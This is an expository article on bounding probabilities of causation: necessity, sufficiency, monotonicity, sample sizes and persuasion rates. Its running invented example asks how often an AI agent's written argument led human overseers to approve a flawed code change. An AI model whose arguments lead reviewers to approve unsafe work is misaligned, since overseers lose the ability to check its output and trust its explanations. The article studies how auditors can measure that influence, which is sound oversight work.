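In the late 1980s, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins developed models in which a person's outcome under a given exposure can depend on chance. *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) defines stochastic counterfactuals this way, giving each individual a probability distribution of outcomes under each exposure instead of one fixed outcome. An overseer would have one probability of saying "safe" with the argument and another without it. Fixed response types are the special case in which every probability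 is 0 or 1.

Suppose that all overseers in the invented experiment are alike. Each has a 0.7 chance of saying "safe" with the argument and a 0.4 chance without it. To calculate PN, we also need to know how the two situations go together. Park and colleagues allow them to be independent, fully synchronised or anything in between. If they are independent, the probability of each pair of conclusions is a simple product:

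- "safe" only with the argument: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- "safe" only without it: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- "safe" either way: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- "safe" neither way: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

PN is then 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. Of the 350 overseers who read the argument and said "safe", we expect that 210 would not have said "safe" without it.

A population with fixed response types in these same proportions would produce the same experimental results and the same PN. In that population, 210 of the 350 approvers would differ from the other 140, and someone who knew enough about them could in principle tell the two groups apart. If instead all overseers are alike and each has only a chance of approving, no such difference exists among the approvers.

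The figure of 0.60 also depends on the two verdicts being independent. One random number between 0 and 1 could instead settle both, so that an overseer says "safe" with the argument if the number is below 0.7 and without it if the number is below 0.4. Her chances would be unchanged, but PN would fall to 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, as in Model A. The two chances alone give no reason to prefer either rule.

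Under independence, PN can also be high even if the argument has no effect. Suppose overseers have a 0.4 chance of saying "safe" whether or not they see the argument. Among those who see it and say "safe", 60% would not have said so without it, because an independent second judgement would differ that often. The 0.60 therefore measures how unstable the verdicts are, not how much the argument influenced them.

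Real overseers probably differ from one another, and each is somewhat unpredictable. Suppose half are lenient, with a 0.9 chance of saying "safe" with the argument and 0.7 without it, and half are strict, with chances of 0.5 and 0.1. The overall shares are still 70% and 40%. If each overseer's two verdicts are independent given her chances, PN is 0.51, because most of those who approve after reading the argument are lenient and might well have approved without it.

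If only chances exist, the meaning of 0.60 in the case where all overseers are alike depends on one's philosophical view. People who believe in definite counterfactual facts can read it as the probability that a particular approver would not have said "safe" without the argument. For Hájek, "she would not have said 'safe'" is literally false of all 350 approvers, so the share of whom it is true is zero. He can still accept that each of them would have had a 60% chance of not saying "safe", and that the argument raised that approver's chance of saying "safe" from 40% to 70%. Neither claim requires pairing her verdicts with and without the argument.

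## How narrowly can data bound the probability that the argument made the difference?

The invented experiment puts PN between 0.43 and 0.86. This range is wide, but deriving it requires no assumption about how overseers respond to arguments, and further data can narrow it.

Tian and Pearl compute such ranges by linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of unknowns subject to given equations and limits. Here the unknowns are the shares of the four response types, which must satisfy the three equations set out earlier and cannot be negative. The quantity to minimise and maximise is the persuaded share (PNS).

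This case is small enough to solve by hand. With the argument, 70% of overseers say "safe", and at most 40% would say so without it, so the argument persuades at least 30%. It cannot persuade more than 60%, because only 60% would fail to say "safe" without it. If p1 is the share who say "safe" with the argument and p0 the share who say "safe" without it, the general rule is:

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

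Dividing these limits by p1 gives the range for PN, and dividing them by 1 − p0 gives the range for PS.

| | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| PN | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| PS | 0.50 | 1 |

These bounds are sharp because models A and B reach the two ends, and mixtures of them reach every value in between. The range for PN differs from a confidence interval because the data support every value in it equally, including the midpoint of 0.64 and both ends.

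Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease (a relative risk p1/p0 above 2). The lower bound on PN is 1 − p0/p1, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5. In the invented experiment, the ratio is only 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the argument more likely than not made the difference to an approval, since PN might be below 0.5 or as high as 0.86.

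### Adding records of overseers who chose what to read

A company may also have records of ordinary reviews, in which overseers decided for themselves whether to open the agent's argument. Suppose, again as an invention, that the records for the same code change look like this:

| | Said "safe" | Did not say "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the argument | 45% | 5% |
| Did not open it | 10% | 40% |

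From the records alone, PNS could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85, and PN anywhere from 0 to 1. Of the overseers who opened the argument, 90% said "safe", against 20% of those who didn't. Someone who mistakenly assumed that overseers were randomly assigned to open it would calculate that PN is at least 0.78. But combined with the experiment, the same records show that PN is at most 0.44 for overseers who chose to open the argument.

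To combine the two sources, Tian and Pearl split each response type by what people chose, which gives eight unknown shares instead of four. The records and the experiment then impose these equations:

- persuaded openers + safe-either-way openers = 0.45
- put-off openers + unsafe-either-way openers = 0.05
- put-off non-openers + safe-either-way non-openers = 0.10
- persuaded non-openers + unsafe-either-way non-openers = 0.40
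- everyone persuaded + everyone safe either way = 0.70
- everyone put off + everyone safe either way = 0.40

The figures here and below are percentages of all overseers, half of whom opened the argument. If everybody saw the argument, 70% would say "safe". Openers account for 45 of those 70 points, so non-openers must account for the other 25. If nobody saw it, 40% would say "safe". Non-openers account for 10 of those points, so openers must account for the other 30. We now know how each group would have divided under the condition it did not choose.

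| | "Safe" with the argument | "Safe" without it | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openers (50%) | 45% | 30% | 15% to 20% |
| Non-openers (50%) | 25% | 10% | 15% to 25% |
| All overseers | 70% | 40% | 30% to 45% |

The upper limit on PNS falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Openers who would not have said "safe" without the argument make up only 20% of the whole group, so the argument cannot have persuaded more openers than that. Non-openers who would say "safe" if they saw the argument make up only 25% of the whole group, and the two shares add up to the new limit.

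For PN, now among overseers who chose to open the argument and said "safe", the general formula is:

[P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(A = 1, Y = 1) ≤ PN ≤ [P(Y(0) = 0) − P(A = 0, Y = 0)] / P(A = 1, Y = 1)

with 0 and 1 as outer limits. The lower end is (0.55 − 0.40)/0.45, or 0.33, and the upper end is (0.60 − 0.40)/0.45, or 0.44. PS, for those who left the argument unopened and did not say "safe", lies between 0.38 and 0.63.

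The new and old ranges for PN barely overlap, but they do not conflict because they describe different groups of overseers. The experiment showed the argument to a random half of overseers. Those who open it by choice are more inclined to approve anyway (60% would do so without it), so a smaller share of their approvals depends on it. For overseers randomly assigned to see the argument, the new limits on PNS put PN between 0.43 and 0.64.

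The bounds narrow because openers and non-openers differ. Shu and Li (2026) point out in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that observational records can add information to an experiment only if people's choices depend on their response types. The same self-selection makes the records misleading when used alone. If half the overseers had opened the argument for reasons unrelated to their types, the four cells of the records would have held 35%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and PNS would still range from 0.30 to 0.60.

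Records can raise the lower limit too. *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (Li and Pearl, 2022) describes an imaginary vaccine trial in which 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people escape infection. The trial alone puts PNS (the share whom the vaccine would save from infection) between 0.05 and 0.52. Adding records of 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated narrows the range to 0.33 to 0.41. The imaginary company in the paper takes this as proof that the vaccine is effective. But the net benefit is only 5 percentage points, so if the vaccine protects at least 33% of people, at least 28% would catch the virus only if vaccinated. A team that found a similarly high PNS for an agent's argument would also have to ask how many overseers would have believed the claim only if they hadn't heard the argument.

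Li and Pearl also estimate how much records are likely to help before anyone collects them. They assume that the relevant totals in the records are equally likely to take any value the experiment allows. For the invented experiment's 70% and 40%, their formulas show that records would raise the lower limit on PNS by an expected 0.10 and reduce the upper limit by an expected 0.13. The expected gain is largest when both percentages are near 50 and small when verdicts are nearly unanimous. In their example of a discount that cuts purchases from 90% to 10%, the lower limit would rise by an expected 0.01.

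All these calculations require both data sets to describe the same population and the same argument. The 25% for non-openers came from subtracting a number in the records from a number in the experiment. That is valid only if an overseer who opened the argument in ordinary work would have reached the same conclusion when the experimenters showed it to her. This might not hold if the agent's developers rewrote the argument in between, if the records covered easier code changes, or if people read more carefully when they know they are in a study. "Without the argument" must also mean the same thing in both data sets. An overseer who leaves an argument unopened knows that the agent offered one, but an overseer in the experiment who isn't shown the argument may not know it exists.

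A simple check can reveal some mismatches between the records and the experiment. In the records, 45% of all overseers opened the argument and said "safe", and 5% opened it and did not. The share saying "safe" must therefore lie between 45% and 95% if everybody saw the argument, and between 10% and 60% if nobody did. The experiment's results, 70% with the argument and 40% without it, fall within these ranges. A result of 35% with the argument would have shown that the two sources described different populations. Results within the ranges don't prove that the populations match, since two quite different populations can easily produce such numbers.

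### Sorting overseers by their earlier leaning

Experimenters can also narrow the range by recording something about each overseer before the random draw. Suppose they let every overseer glance at the code change and then asked which way each one leaned. Half leaned towards "safe", and the experiment's results differed between that half and the rest. The percentages in each row below refer to the overseers in that row.

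| | "Safe" with the argument | "Safe" without it | Persuaded | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards "safe" | 90% | 75% | 15% to 25% | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Did not | 50% | 5% | 45% to 50% | 0.90 to 1 |
| All overseers | 70% | 40% | 30% to 37.5% | 0.43 to 0.54 |

The overall percentages are the same as before, but the upper limit on PNS is now 0.375 instead of 0.60. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derive bounds of this kind by calculating the limits within each group and averaging them. They explain that this improves the bounds because each group can use its own tightest limit, while the unsorted calculation has to apply one limit to everybody. The tightest upper limit is 25% for leaners, which is the share who would not say "safe" without the argument, and 50% for the others, which is the share who say "safe" with it.

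The change in PN matters more to an auditor. For an overseer who read the argument and approved, PN is between 0.43 and 0.86 if her initial leaning is unknown. If she is known to have leaned towards "safe" from the start, PN is at most 0.28, so the argument probably made no difference. If she is known not to have leaned that way, PN is at least 0.90.

The lower limit on PNS did not move, because the argument raised approvals in both groups. It would rise if the argument raised approvals in one group and lowered them in the other. For example, approvals might rise from 25% to 95% among novices and fall from 55% to 45% among experts. With equal numbers of each, overall approval would still rise from 40% to 70%, but the argument would now persuade at least 70% of novices, or 35% of all overseers. It would also dissuade at least 10% of experts, which would refute the assumption that it never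 dissuades anyone.

Only some recorded variables are suitable for sorting overseers. Kuroki and Cai include variables that the treatment affects, but *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) restricts the method to variables that the treatment does not affect. For example, if researchers sorted overseers by how suspicious they felt at the end, the suspicious group in one condition would contain people whom the argument had made suspicious, and the suspicious group in the other condition would not, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

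### Similar overseers and the one overseer

A PN of 0.17 to 0.28 describes overseers who leaned towards "safe", saw the argument and approved. It applies to a particular overseer only as a member of that group, and she also belongs to many others. Suppose that a fifth of leaners do not know the programming language, and that 90% of this fifth say "safe" with the argument but only 10% without it. The other leaners say "safe" about 90% of the time either way. All the figures for leaners in the table above still hold, yet PN is between 0.89 and 1 for an approver who does not know the language. Both ranges are correct, but an auditor who knew only her leaning could not tell that the second was so different.

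Measuring more traits generally narrows the bounds. Within any group, the gap between the highest and lowest possible PNS equals the smallest of four numbers: p1, p0, 1 − p1 and 1 − p0. In other words, the gap is how far the approval rates are from 0% or 100%, using whichever rate is closer to either limit. It is 0.30 for all overseers together, 0.10 for leaners and 0.05 for the rest. A trait is therefore useful to the extent that it makes verdicts predictable in at least one of the two conditions. If overseers with a certain combination of traits never approved without the argument, it must have persuaded all those who approved with it, and their PN would be exactly 1.

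Even if the company grouped overseers by every measurable trait, two overseers with identical records might reach different verdicts in the same condition because of something nobody measured, an interruption after the random draw, or chance. Unless a group's approval rate with or without the argument was 0% or 100%, the data would not show how many of the overseers who approved with the argument would also have approved without it.

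### Recording what the argument changes

Researchers can also treat events between the argument and the verdict as mediators, variables through which the argument affects the verdict. Suppose the review software logs whether each overseer inspects the function that contains the flaw. Without the argument, 60% inspect it, and with the argument only 20% do. In both conditions, 10% of those who inspect it and 85% of those who don't say "safe". Overall, 70% say "safe" with the argument and 40% without it, as before.

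Let us assume further that the argument affects verdicts only by changing who inspects the function, which makes inspection a "pure" mediator, and that nothing unrecorded influences both inspection and verdict. An overseer whose decision to inspect would be the same either way would then also give the same verdict either way. To be persuaded, she has to be someone whose decision to inspect depends on the argument, and there are only two ways for this to happen:

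- She inspects the function only without the argument, and would approve only if she had not inspected it. At most 60% of overseers fit the first condition and at most 85% fit the second, which gives 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51.
- She inspects it only with the argument, and would approve only if she had inspected it. At most 20% fit the first condition and at most 10% the second, which gives 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

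The upper bound on PNS falls from 0.60 to 0.53, and the upper bound on PN falls from 0.86 to 0.76, while the lower bounds don't change. Shu, Lei and Li's results on mediators show the same pattern, with an extra term in the upper bound and the lower bound unchanged.

This gain is modest and requires strong assumptions. The agent's paragraphs might reassure an overseer directly, whatever she inspects. Shu and colleagues' formula for mediators that carry only part of an effect gives an upper limit of 0.61 on these numbers, which is worse than the 0.60 from the experiment alone. Trusting overseers might also be less likely to inspect the code and more likely to approve it for other reasons, which would make multiplying the percentages invalid.

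An analyst can use such knowledge without a complete causal diagram. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) assign an unknown share to every combination of potential conclusions, traits and choice, and turn each available piece of information into a further constraint on those shares. Suppose one experiment recorded overseers' leanings and another recorded their knowledge of the programming language, but no study recorded both. Each experiment would contribute the equations it can support, and no one would have to guess how leaning and knowledge are related. Mediators add equations that multiply unknowns together, which makes the problem nonlinear. In Xie and Li's simulations, the extra constraints consistently produced tighter bounds than Tian and Pearl's.

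### More than two verdicts

Real reviewers often have more options than "safe" and "not safe". Suppose a reviewer who does not call the change safe can either refer it to a colleague or reject it.

| | Safe | Refer | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the argument | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Without it | 40% | 35% | 25% |

A safety team may care most about overseers who would have rejected the change but approved it after reading the argument. Their share is between zero and 25%. It could be zero because the argument might have turned only referrals into approvals. The share who moved from "refer" to "safe" is between 5% and 35%. In total, the argument persuaded 30% to 60% of overseers, but we can learn less from the experiment about each particular change of mind than about all of them together.

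The original linear programme quickly becomes too big for larger problems because it needs one unknown for every combination of a response type and a treatment received. Three treatments and three outcomes require 81 unknowns, and five of each require 15,625. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) gives general bounds that build up recursively from simpler cases. According to Shu and Li, those bounds are valid but not sharp. Shu and two co-authors then found explicit formulas and checked by computer that they were sharp for variables with three or four values. Shu and Li have now proved the formulas sharp for any finite number of treatments and outcomes. A team comparing several arguments and several verdicts can therefore use the formulas, instead of solving a huge programme, to calculate the narrowest range that experiments and records allow.

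With more conditions, however, the lower limit tends to fall to zero. When the only data come from an experiment, the probability that one person would show a given outcome under each of k conditions has a lower limit above zero only if the k separate probabilities add up to more than k − 1. Shu and colleagues use a made-up study of a diabetes drug to show how misleading the separate probabilities can be. About 63% of people would stay free of diabetes if they took the drug regularly, 55% would develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and 56% would develop diabetes if they never took it. Each figure is above half, so the company claims that the drug works as intended. Yet the share of people who would respond in all three ways could be anywhere from 0 to 55.1%. Sorting people by family history lowers the upper limit to 3.3%, because in each group one of the three responses occurs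 in only one person in thirty.

### Ratings from 0 to 100

If overseers rate their confidence that a change is safe, defining "the argument made the difference" requires one or two rating thresholds. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a general probability of necessity with one threshold for the observed outcome and another for the hypothetical one. Among overseers who read the argument and gave a rating of 90 or more, this could be the share who would have given a rating below 60 without it.

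Suppose that a rating of 60 or more counts as "safe", that 40% of overseers reach 60 without the argument, and that 50% reach 90 with it. At most 40 of those 50 points could come from people who would have reached 60 anyway, so at least 10 must come from people who would not have. The general probability of necessity is thus at least 10/50, or 0.20. It could also be 1, because the 60% who would rate the change below 60 without the argument could include everyone who gives 90 or more with it. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, the widest limits on how two quantities can go together when we know only how each is distributed. The limits on PNS at the start of this section are the same bounds applied to yes-or-no judgments.

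Chaoge and colleagues narrow the bounds by restricting how strongly the two potential outcomes depend on each other. An expert might judge that overseers who would give higher ratings without the argument also tend to give higher ratings with it, without knowing how strong the tendency is. In the example, this lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.60, which is what the probability would be if the two ratings were independent. The data cannot confirm the restriction, so the narrower range is only as credible as the expert's judgement.

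We can also bound the share of overseers whose rating the argument raised by more than 20 points. For a lower limit, we compare the conditions at two levels that are 20 points apart. If 60% of overseers give 80 or more with the argument, and 40% give 60 or more without it, at least 20% must have moved from below 60 to 80 or above. For an upper limit, suppose that 25% would give 80 or more without the argument. Their ratings have no room to rise by more than 20 points, so at most 75% of overseers can have moved that far. The Makarov bounds are the best limits that such comparisons give across all possible levels. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) traces them to Makarov's 1982 result for the sum of two random variables, which also applies to differences.

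Like the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, the Makarov bounds use only the separate distributions of the two outcomes. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that they may be narrower within a subgroup, and that similar bounds exist when people choose their own treatment, though these may be too wide to be informative. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends the Makarov bounds to the share of people whom a treatment harms directly or through a particular mediator. For overseers, this could separately bound the share misled because the argument discouraged them from inspecting the code and the share misled by its reassurance alone.

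The Makarov bounds are sharp for one question at a time. There may be no single population that fits the data and has both the smallest possible share of overseers who rose by more than 20 points and the smallest possible share who rose by more than 40. A chart of the lowest possible share for every number of points could therefore show a pattern that no group of overseers could have. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) described finding exactly which whole distributions of effects are possible as an open problem.

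### How many overseers are enough?

All the ranges so far treat the percentages as exact. With 500 overseers in each condition, allowing for sampling error at the usual 95% confidence level lowers the lower limit on PNS by about 0.06 and raises the upper limit by about 0.04. The range then widens from 0.30 to 0.60 to about 0.24 to 0.64. With 5,000 overseers in each condition, it would be about 0.28 to 0.61.

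A team that combines an experiment with records has to estimate more quantities. Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, added up the largest errors that each estimate might contain and calculated that 6,147 participants in the experiment and 6,147 people in the records would keep the error in the limits on PNS within 0.05. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, reduced the requirement to 1,921 of each, with the participants split equally between the two conditions, because they took into account that independent errors partly cancel. That number covers the worst case, and in their simulations the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 of each.

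The bounds on PNS are harder to estimate when two of the competing limits are nearly equal. The upper bound is the smallest of several limits, and random error makes the smallest of several estimates tend to come out too low. The lower bound is the largest of several limits, so its estimate tends to come out too high, and the reported range can be narrower than the data justify. Cheng and colleagues show that when two limits tie exactly, the usual normal approximation does not apply and the standard bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, fails. They offer a numerical method that works without knowing which limits are tied.

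Sorting overseers into many groups makes this problem worse. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, more than the number of overseers in the invented experiment. Most groups would contain one person or nobody, and many would have nobody in one of the two conditions. If a group had two overseers who saw the argument and both approved, its estimated approval rate would be 100% and its range for PN would shrink to a single value, but only because the group was so small. To get Cheng and colleagues' worst-case guarantee for each group, a team needs 1,921 participants and 1,921 records per group.

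## What follows if an argument never puts anyone off?

The invented experiment leaves PN anywhere between 0.43 and 0.86 because it does not show how many overseers the argument puts off. If we assume that it puts nobody off, the range shrinks to a single value.

Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. In the code change example, it means that every overseer who would say "safe" without the argument would also say it with the argument. Epidemiologists often call it "no prevention", because it means an exposure never protects anyone from the disease.

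With no put-off overseers, the 40% who say "safe" without the argument must all be safe either way, so the mix of types is that of Model A. This gives:

- PNS = p1 − p0 = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30
- PN = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − 1/(p1/p0) = 0.43
- PS = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) = 0.50

Each value is the lowest in its earlier range.

Epidemiologists call the formula for PN the excess risk ratio, and often report it as the fraction of cases "attributable" to an exposure. Tian and Pearl consider that label a misnomer. The ratio is calculated from frequencies alone, and it measures attribution only if nothing confounds the comparison and the exposure prevents no cases, which are assumptions researchers rarely state.

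### The rule that the risk must double

Courts apply the legal standard "more probable than not", which requires a PN above 0.5, by requiring that an exposure more than double the risk. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative because, if nothing confounds the comparison, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees a PN above 0.5 even without monotonicity.

The rule can be read backwards only if the argument puts nobody off. On that assumption, the agent's developer could conclude from the ratio of 1.75 in the invented experiment that the argument probably made no difference to any given approval. The experiment alone would show that PN is below 0.5 only if more than 65% of overseers approved without the argument, which would make the ratio less than about 1.08.

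Tian and Pearl give an imaginary lawsuit in which the ratio is small but the drug is certain to have caused the death. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not assigned it. The ratio is 1.14, and the excess risk ratio is only 0.125. But the patient in the lawsuit chose to take the drug, and there are also records of patients who chose for themselves. Half of them took it, and 2 in 1,000 of those died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who did not take it.

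The trial shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 in every 1,000 people would die. People who declined it are half the population and die at a rate of 28 in 1,000, which accounts for all 14 deaths. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and PN for those who took it and died is 1. This holds with or without monotonicity. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers, but a similar gap could arise in oversight if the approval under review came from someone who chose to open the argument.

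### How many put-off overseers would change the answer?

Monotonicity is useful even when it holds only approximately. If q is again the share of overseers whom the argument puts off, PN is (0.30 + q) / 0.70 and PS is (0.30 + q) / 0.60, so both change little when q is small.

| Put off (q) | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.83 |
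| 30% | 0.86 | 1 |

PN exceeds one half once q exceeds 5%, which is one in eight of the overseers who would approve without the argument. Anyone who concludes from this experiment that the argument probably did not decide an approval is therefore claiming that it puts off fewer than 5% of overseers. Sorting overseers by their earlier leaning would not establish this, because the resulting 37.5% limit on PNS still allows q to be as high as 7.5%.

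In general, PN exceeds one half when q exceeds p0 − p1/2. The conclusion is more robust when the argument has a weaker effect. If 45% of overseers approved with the argument and 40% without it, PN would be 0.11 under monotonicity, and it would reach one half only if the argument put off at least 17.5% of overseers.

### Testing the assumption

Tian and Pearl derive a test that uses an experiment together with records of people who chose for themselves. If the argument puts nobody off, showing it to everyone can only add to the "safe" verdicts in the records, and hiding it from everyone can only reduce them. In symbols:

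P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ 1 − P(A = 1, Y = 0)

P(A = 0, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y(0) = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1)

In the invented records, 45% of all overseers opened the argument and said "safe", and 10% said "safe" without opening it, so P(Y = 1) is 55%. Monotonicity requires the approval rate to be between 55% and 95% if everyone sees the argument, and between 10% and 55% if nobody does. The experiment's rates of 70% and 40% fall within these ranges.

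A result of 50% with the argument would have failed, although it would have passed the earlier check, which only tests whether the two sources could describe the same population. A failure could mean either that the argument puts some people off or that the experiment and the records describe different overseers. Tian and Pearl suggest that if monotonicity is beyond doubt, researchers can use the inequalities to test whether the populations match.

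Passing the test shows only that some monotonic model fits the data, and models in which the argument puts some overseers off fit them too. Together, the experiment and these records place PNS between 0.30 and 0.45, so the argument might put off anywhere from 0 to 15% of overseers.

If we accept monotonicity, the two sources also give a single PN for overseers who opened the argument by choice, which is (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.45, or 0.33. From the records alone, we would estimate 0.78. Tian and Pearl express the difference as a correction for confounding. It equals the approval rate of non-openers minus the approval rate if nobody saw the argument, all divided by the share of overseers who opened it and approved. Here it is (0.20 − 0.40) / 0.45, or −0.44.

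### Do arguments put people off?

"No prevention" can be a reasonable assumption about a poison. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) justifies it for messages on the grounds that persuasion pushes in one direction. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* supports it with a simple model in which people maximise expected utility.

An argument can put an overseer off even if she doesn't find it manipulative. The agent may write that a function checks its inputs, and she may look at the function and see that it doesn't. Without the argument, she might never have looked.

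This possibility makes monotonicity hard to assume in the invented example. The code change has a flaw, so any overseers the argument puts off reach the right verdict because of it. Monotonicity would mean that the agent's explanation never helps anyone see that the change is unsafe. Companies that ask agents to explain their work so that reviewers can check it presumably hope the explanations will help reviewers notice such flaws.

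There is some evidence of backlash outside AI. Jun and Lee reanalyse data from Brehm and Saavedra (2025) on American newspapers around a 1905 Supreme Court ruling that upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. Brehm and Saavedra had labelled a random sample of articles by hand for anti-vaccine content. The analysis covers 813 articles from the 300 days before the ruling and 592 from the 300 days after.

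| Method | Anti-vaccine share just before | Just after | Articles the ruling turned anti-vaccine, among those that would otherwise not have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 18.4% | 23.5% | at least 6.3% |
| Bias-corrected | 17.8% | 29.6% | at least 14.3% |

The conventional estimate in the last column is little more than one standard error from zero, and the bias-corrected one is about two. The comparison is over time, without random assignment, so other events around the date of the ruling could have contributed. It also concerns what newspapers printed, which may differ from how individual readers reacted. The result gives some support to the idea that an authoritative message can backfire, but it can't be used to estimate how many overseers an agent's argument would put off.

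If an argument lowered the approval rate by 10 percentage points, it must have put off at least 10% of overseers. But it may still have put some off if the approval rate rose or stayed the same, as in Model B.

Studies of real persuasion have the same limitation. In the original study of the Chinese curriculum reform, Cantoni and colleagues (2017) found effects that were either in the direction the government intended or statistically insignificant. Jun and Lee note that this is consistent with little net backlash, but some students may still have reacted against a curriculum they saw as coercive. Looking at subgroups helps only if the argument lowers approvals in one of them. A group where it persuades 40% and puts off 10% shows the same 30-point gain as a group where it persuades 30% and puts off nobody.

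### Persuasion rates

Economists who study persuasion rely on monotonicity to calculate the forward and backward persuasion rates from average effects. The forward rate covers only people who would not have acted without the message, so it leaves out what Jun and Lee call "preaching to the converted". The backward rate, which is PN, leaves out people for whom the message was like "talking to a brick wall".

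The forward and backward rates both have the persuaded share as their numerator and differ only in their denominators. Under monotonicity, the persuaded share equals the average effect of the message on those who receive it. In the invented experiment, the forward rate is 0.30/0.60, or 0.50, and the backward rate is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.

The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose an argument raises approvals by 5 percentage points in each of two teams and puts nobody off.

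| | "Safe" with the argument | "Safe" without it | Forward rate | Backward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient team | 95% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Strict team | 5% | 0% | 0.05 | 1 |

In the lenient team, the argument persuades over half of the few people who would otherwise have refused, but hardly any of the team's approvals depend on it. In the strict team, it persuades almost no one, yet every approval depends on it. An auditor who looked only at the average effect would see no difference between the teams.

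DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) introduced the persuasion rate in a study of whether Fox News led people to vote Republican. They compared places where local cable carried the channel with places where it did not. In the notation of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, their measure is:

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the Republican vote shares in places with and without the channel, and eT and eC are the shares of people who watched it. Dividing the difference in vote share by the difference in viewership gives the effect per additional viewer. The last factor rescales this effect to people who would not have voted Republican anyway, where y0 is the share who would have. Since researchers often cannot observe y0, DellaVigna and Kaplan used yC in its place.

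The two parts of the formula can describe different people. The effect per viewer comes from those who watched because the channel was available, while y0 describes everybody. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the measure does not in general give the persuasion rate of any population, and that it can exceed 1 if yC replaces y0.

Suppose a company offers the agent's argument to a randomly chosen half of its teams, and 10% of the overseers in those teams open it. The approval rate is 50% in teams without the offer and 59% in teams with it. The formula gives 0.09/0.10 × 1/0.50, or 1.8, but a share cannot exceed 1. These figures could arise if all the openers would otherwise have refused approval and the argument changed the minds of 90% of them, which would make the persuasion rate among openers 0.9. For all overseers, the same paper gives a lower limit that does not require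 knowing who opened the argument, which here is (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.18. With logs showing that only 10% opened it, the upper limit is 0.98, because nobody knows how the other 90% would have responded.

Without monotonicity, the usual formulas still give lower limits on both rates. Jun and Lee show that these are the best possible limits when the average effect is zero or positive. If the average effect is negative, the lower limit is zero. In the invented experiment, a reported backward rate of 0.43 would be too low by 0.14 if the argument put off 10% of overseers.

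A company might also estimate these rates from a gradual rollout. Suppose approval rose from 35% to 70% in teams given access to arguments, and from 35% to 40% in teams without access. If approval in the first group would also have risen by 5 points without the arguments (the "parallel trends" assumption), it would have reached 40%, and PN under monotonicity is again 0.43. Jun and Lee point out that such a comparison cannot give PS, because it only estimates what people who received the arguments would have done without them. PS depends on how people who never received the arguments would have responded to them.

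### Two kinds of monotonicity in decision support

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) distinguishes a version of monotonicity that experiments can test from one they cannot. The paper studies software that helps people classify images by limiting their choice to a shortlist of labels.

- **Counterfactual monotonicity:** anyone who picks the right label from a list would also have picked it from any shorter version of the list that still contained it.
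- **Interventional monotonicity:** people are on average at least as likely to pick the right label from the shorter list.

Counterfactual monotonicity implies interventional monotonicity, but not the reverse. Interventional monotonicity can hold even if some people do worse with a shorter list, as long as at least as many others do better.

To test the interventional version, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 images. They grouped the images by difficulty and compared people's accuracy with shorter and longer lists that contained the right label. People were more accurate with shorter lists, unless the images were too easy.

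Their evidence for the counterfactual version is indirect. They wanted an algorithm that would learn how long the lists should be. An ordinary algorithm has to try each length on many people, but theirs uses counterfactual monotonicity to fill in unobserved results. Under this assumption, someone who answers correctly would also have succeeded with every shorter list containing the answer, and someone who fails although the list contains the answer would also have failed with every longer list. In 30 simulated runs on 1,080 images, this approach lost less accuracy while learning than ordinary algorithms did, and less than versions that filled in only results that were certain.

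Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez take this as a sign that the assumption may hold, at least approximately. But they also found that their algorithms' performance declined only gradually as they added violations, so we might also see good performance if the assumption failed for a minority of people. Such a failure would matter little for choosing the length of a list, but in the code change example a minority of just over 5% moves PN past one half.

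The study also compared this strict system with a lenient one that let people choose a label outside the list. People were more accurate on average with the strict system. But the strict system forces an error whenever the list omits the right label, even on people who would have been right on their own.

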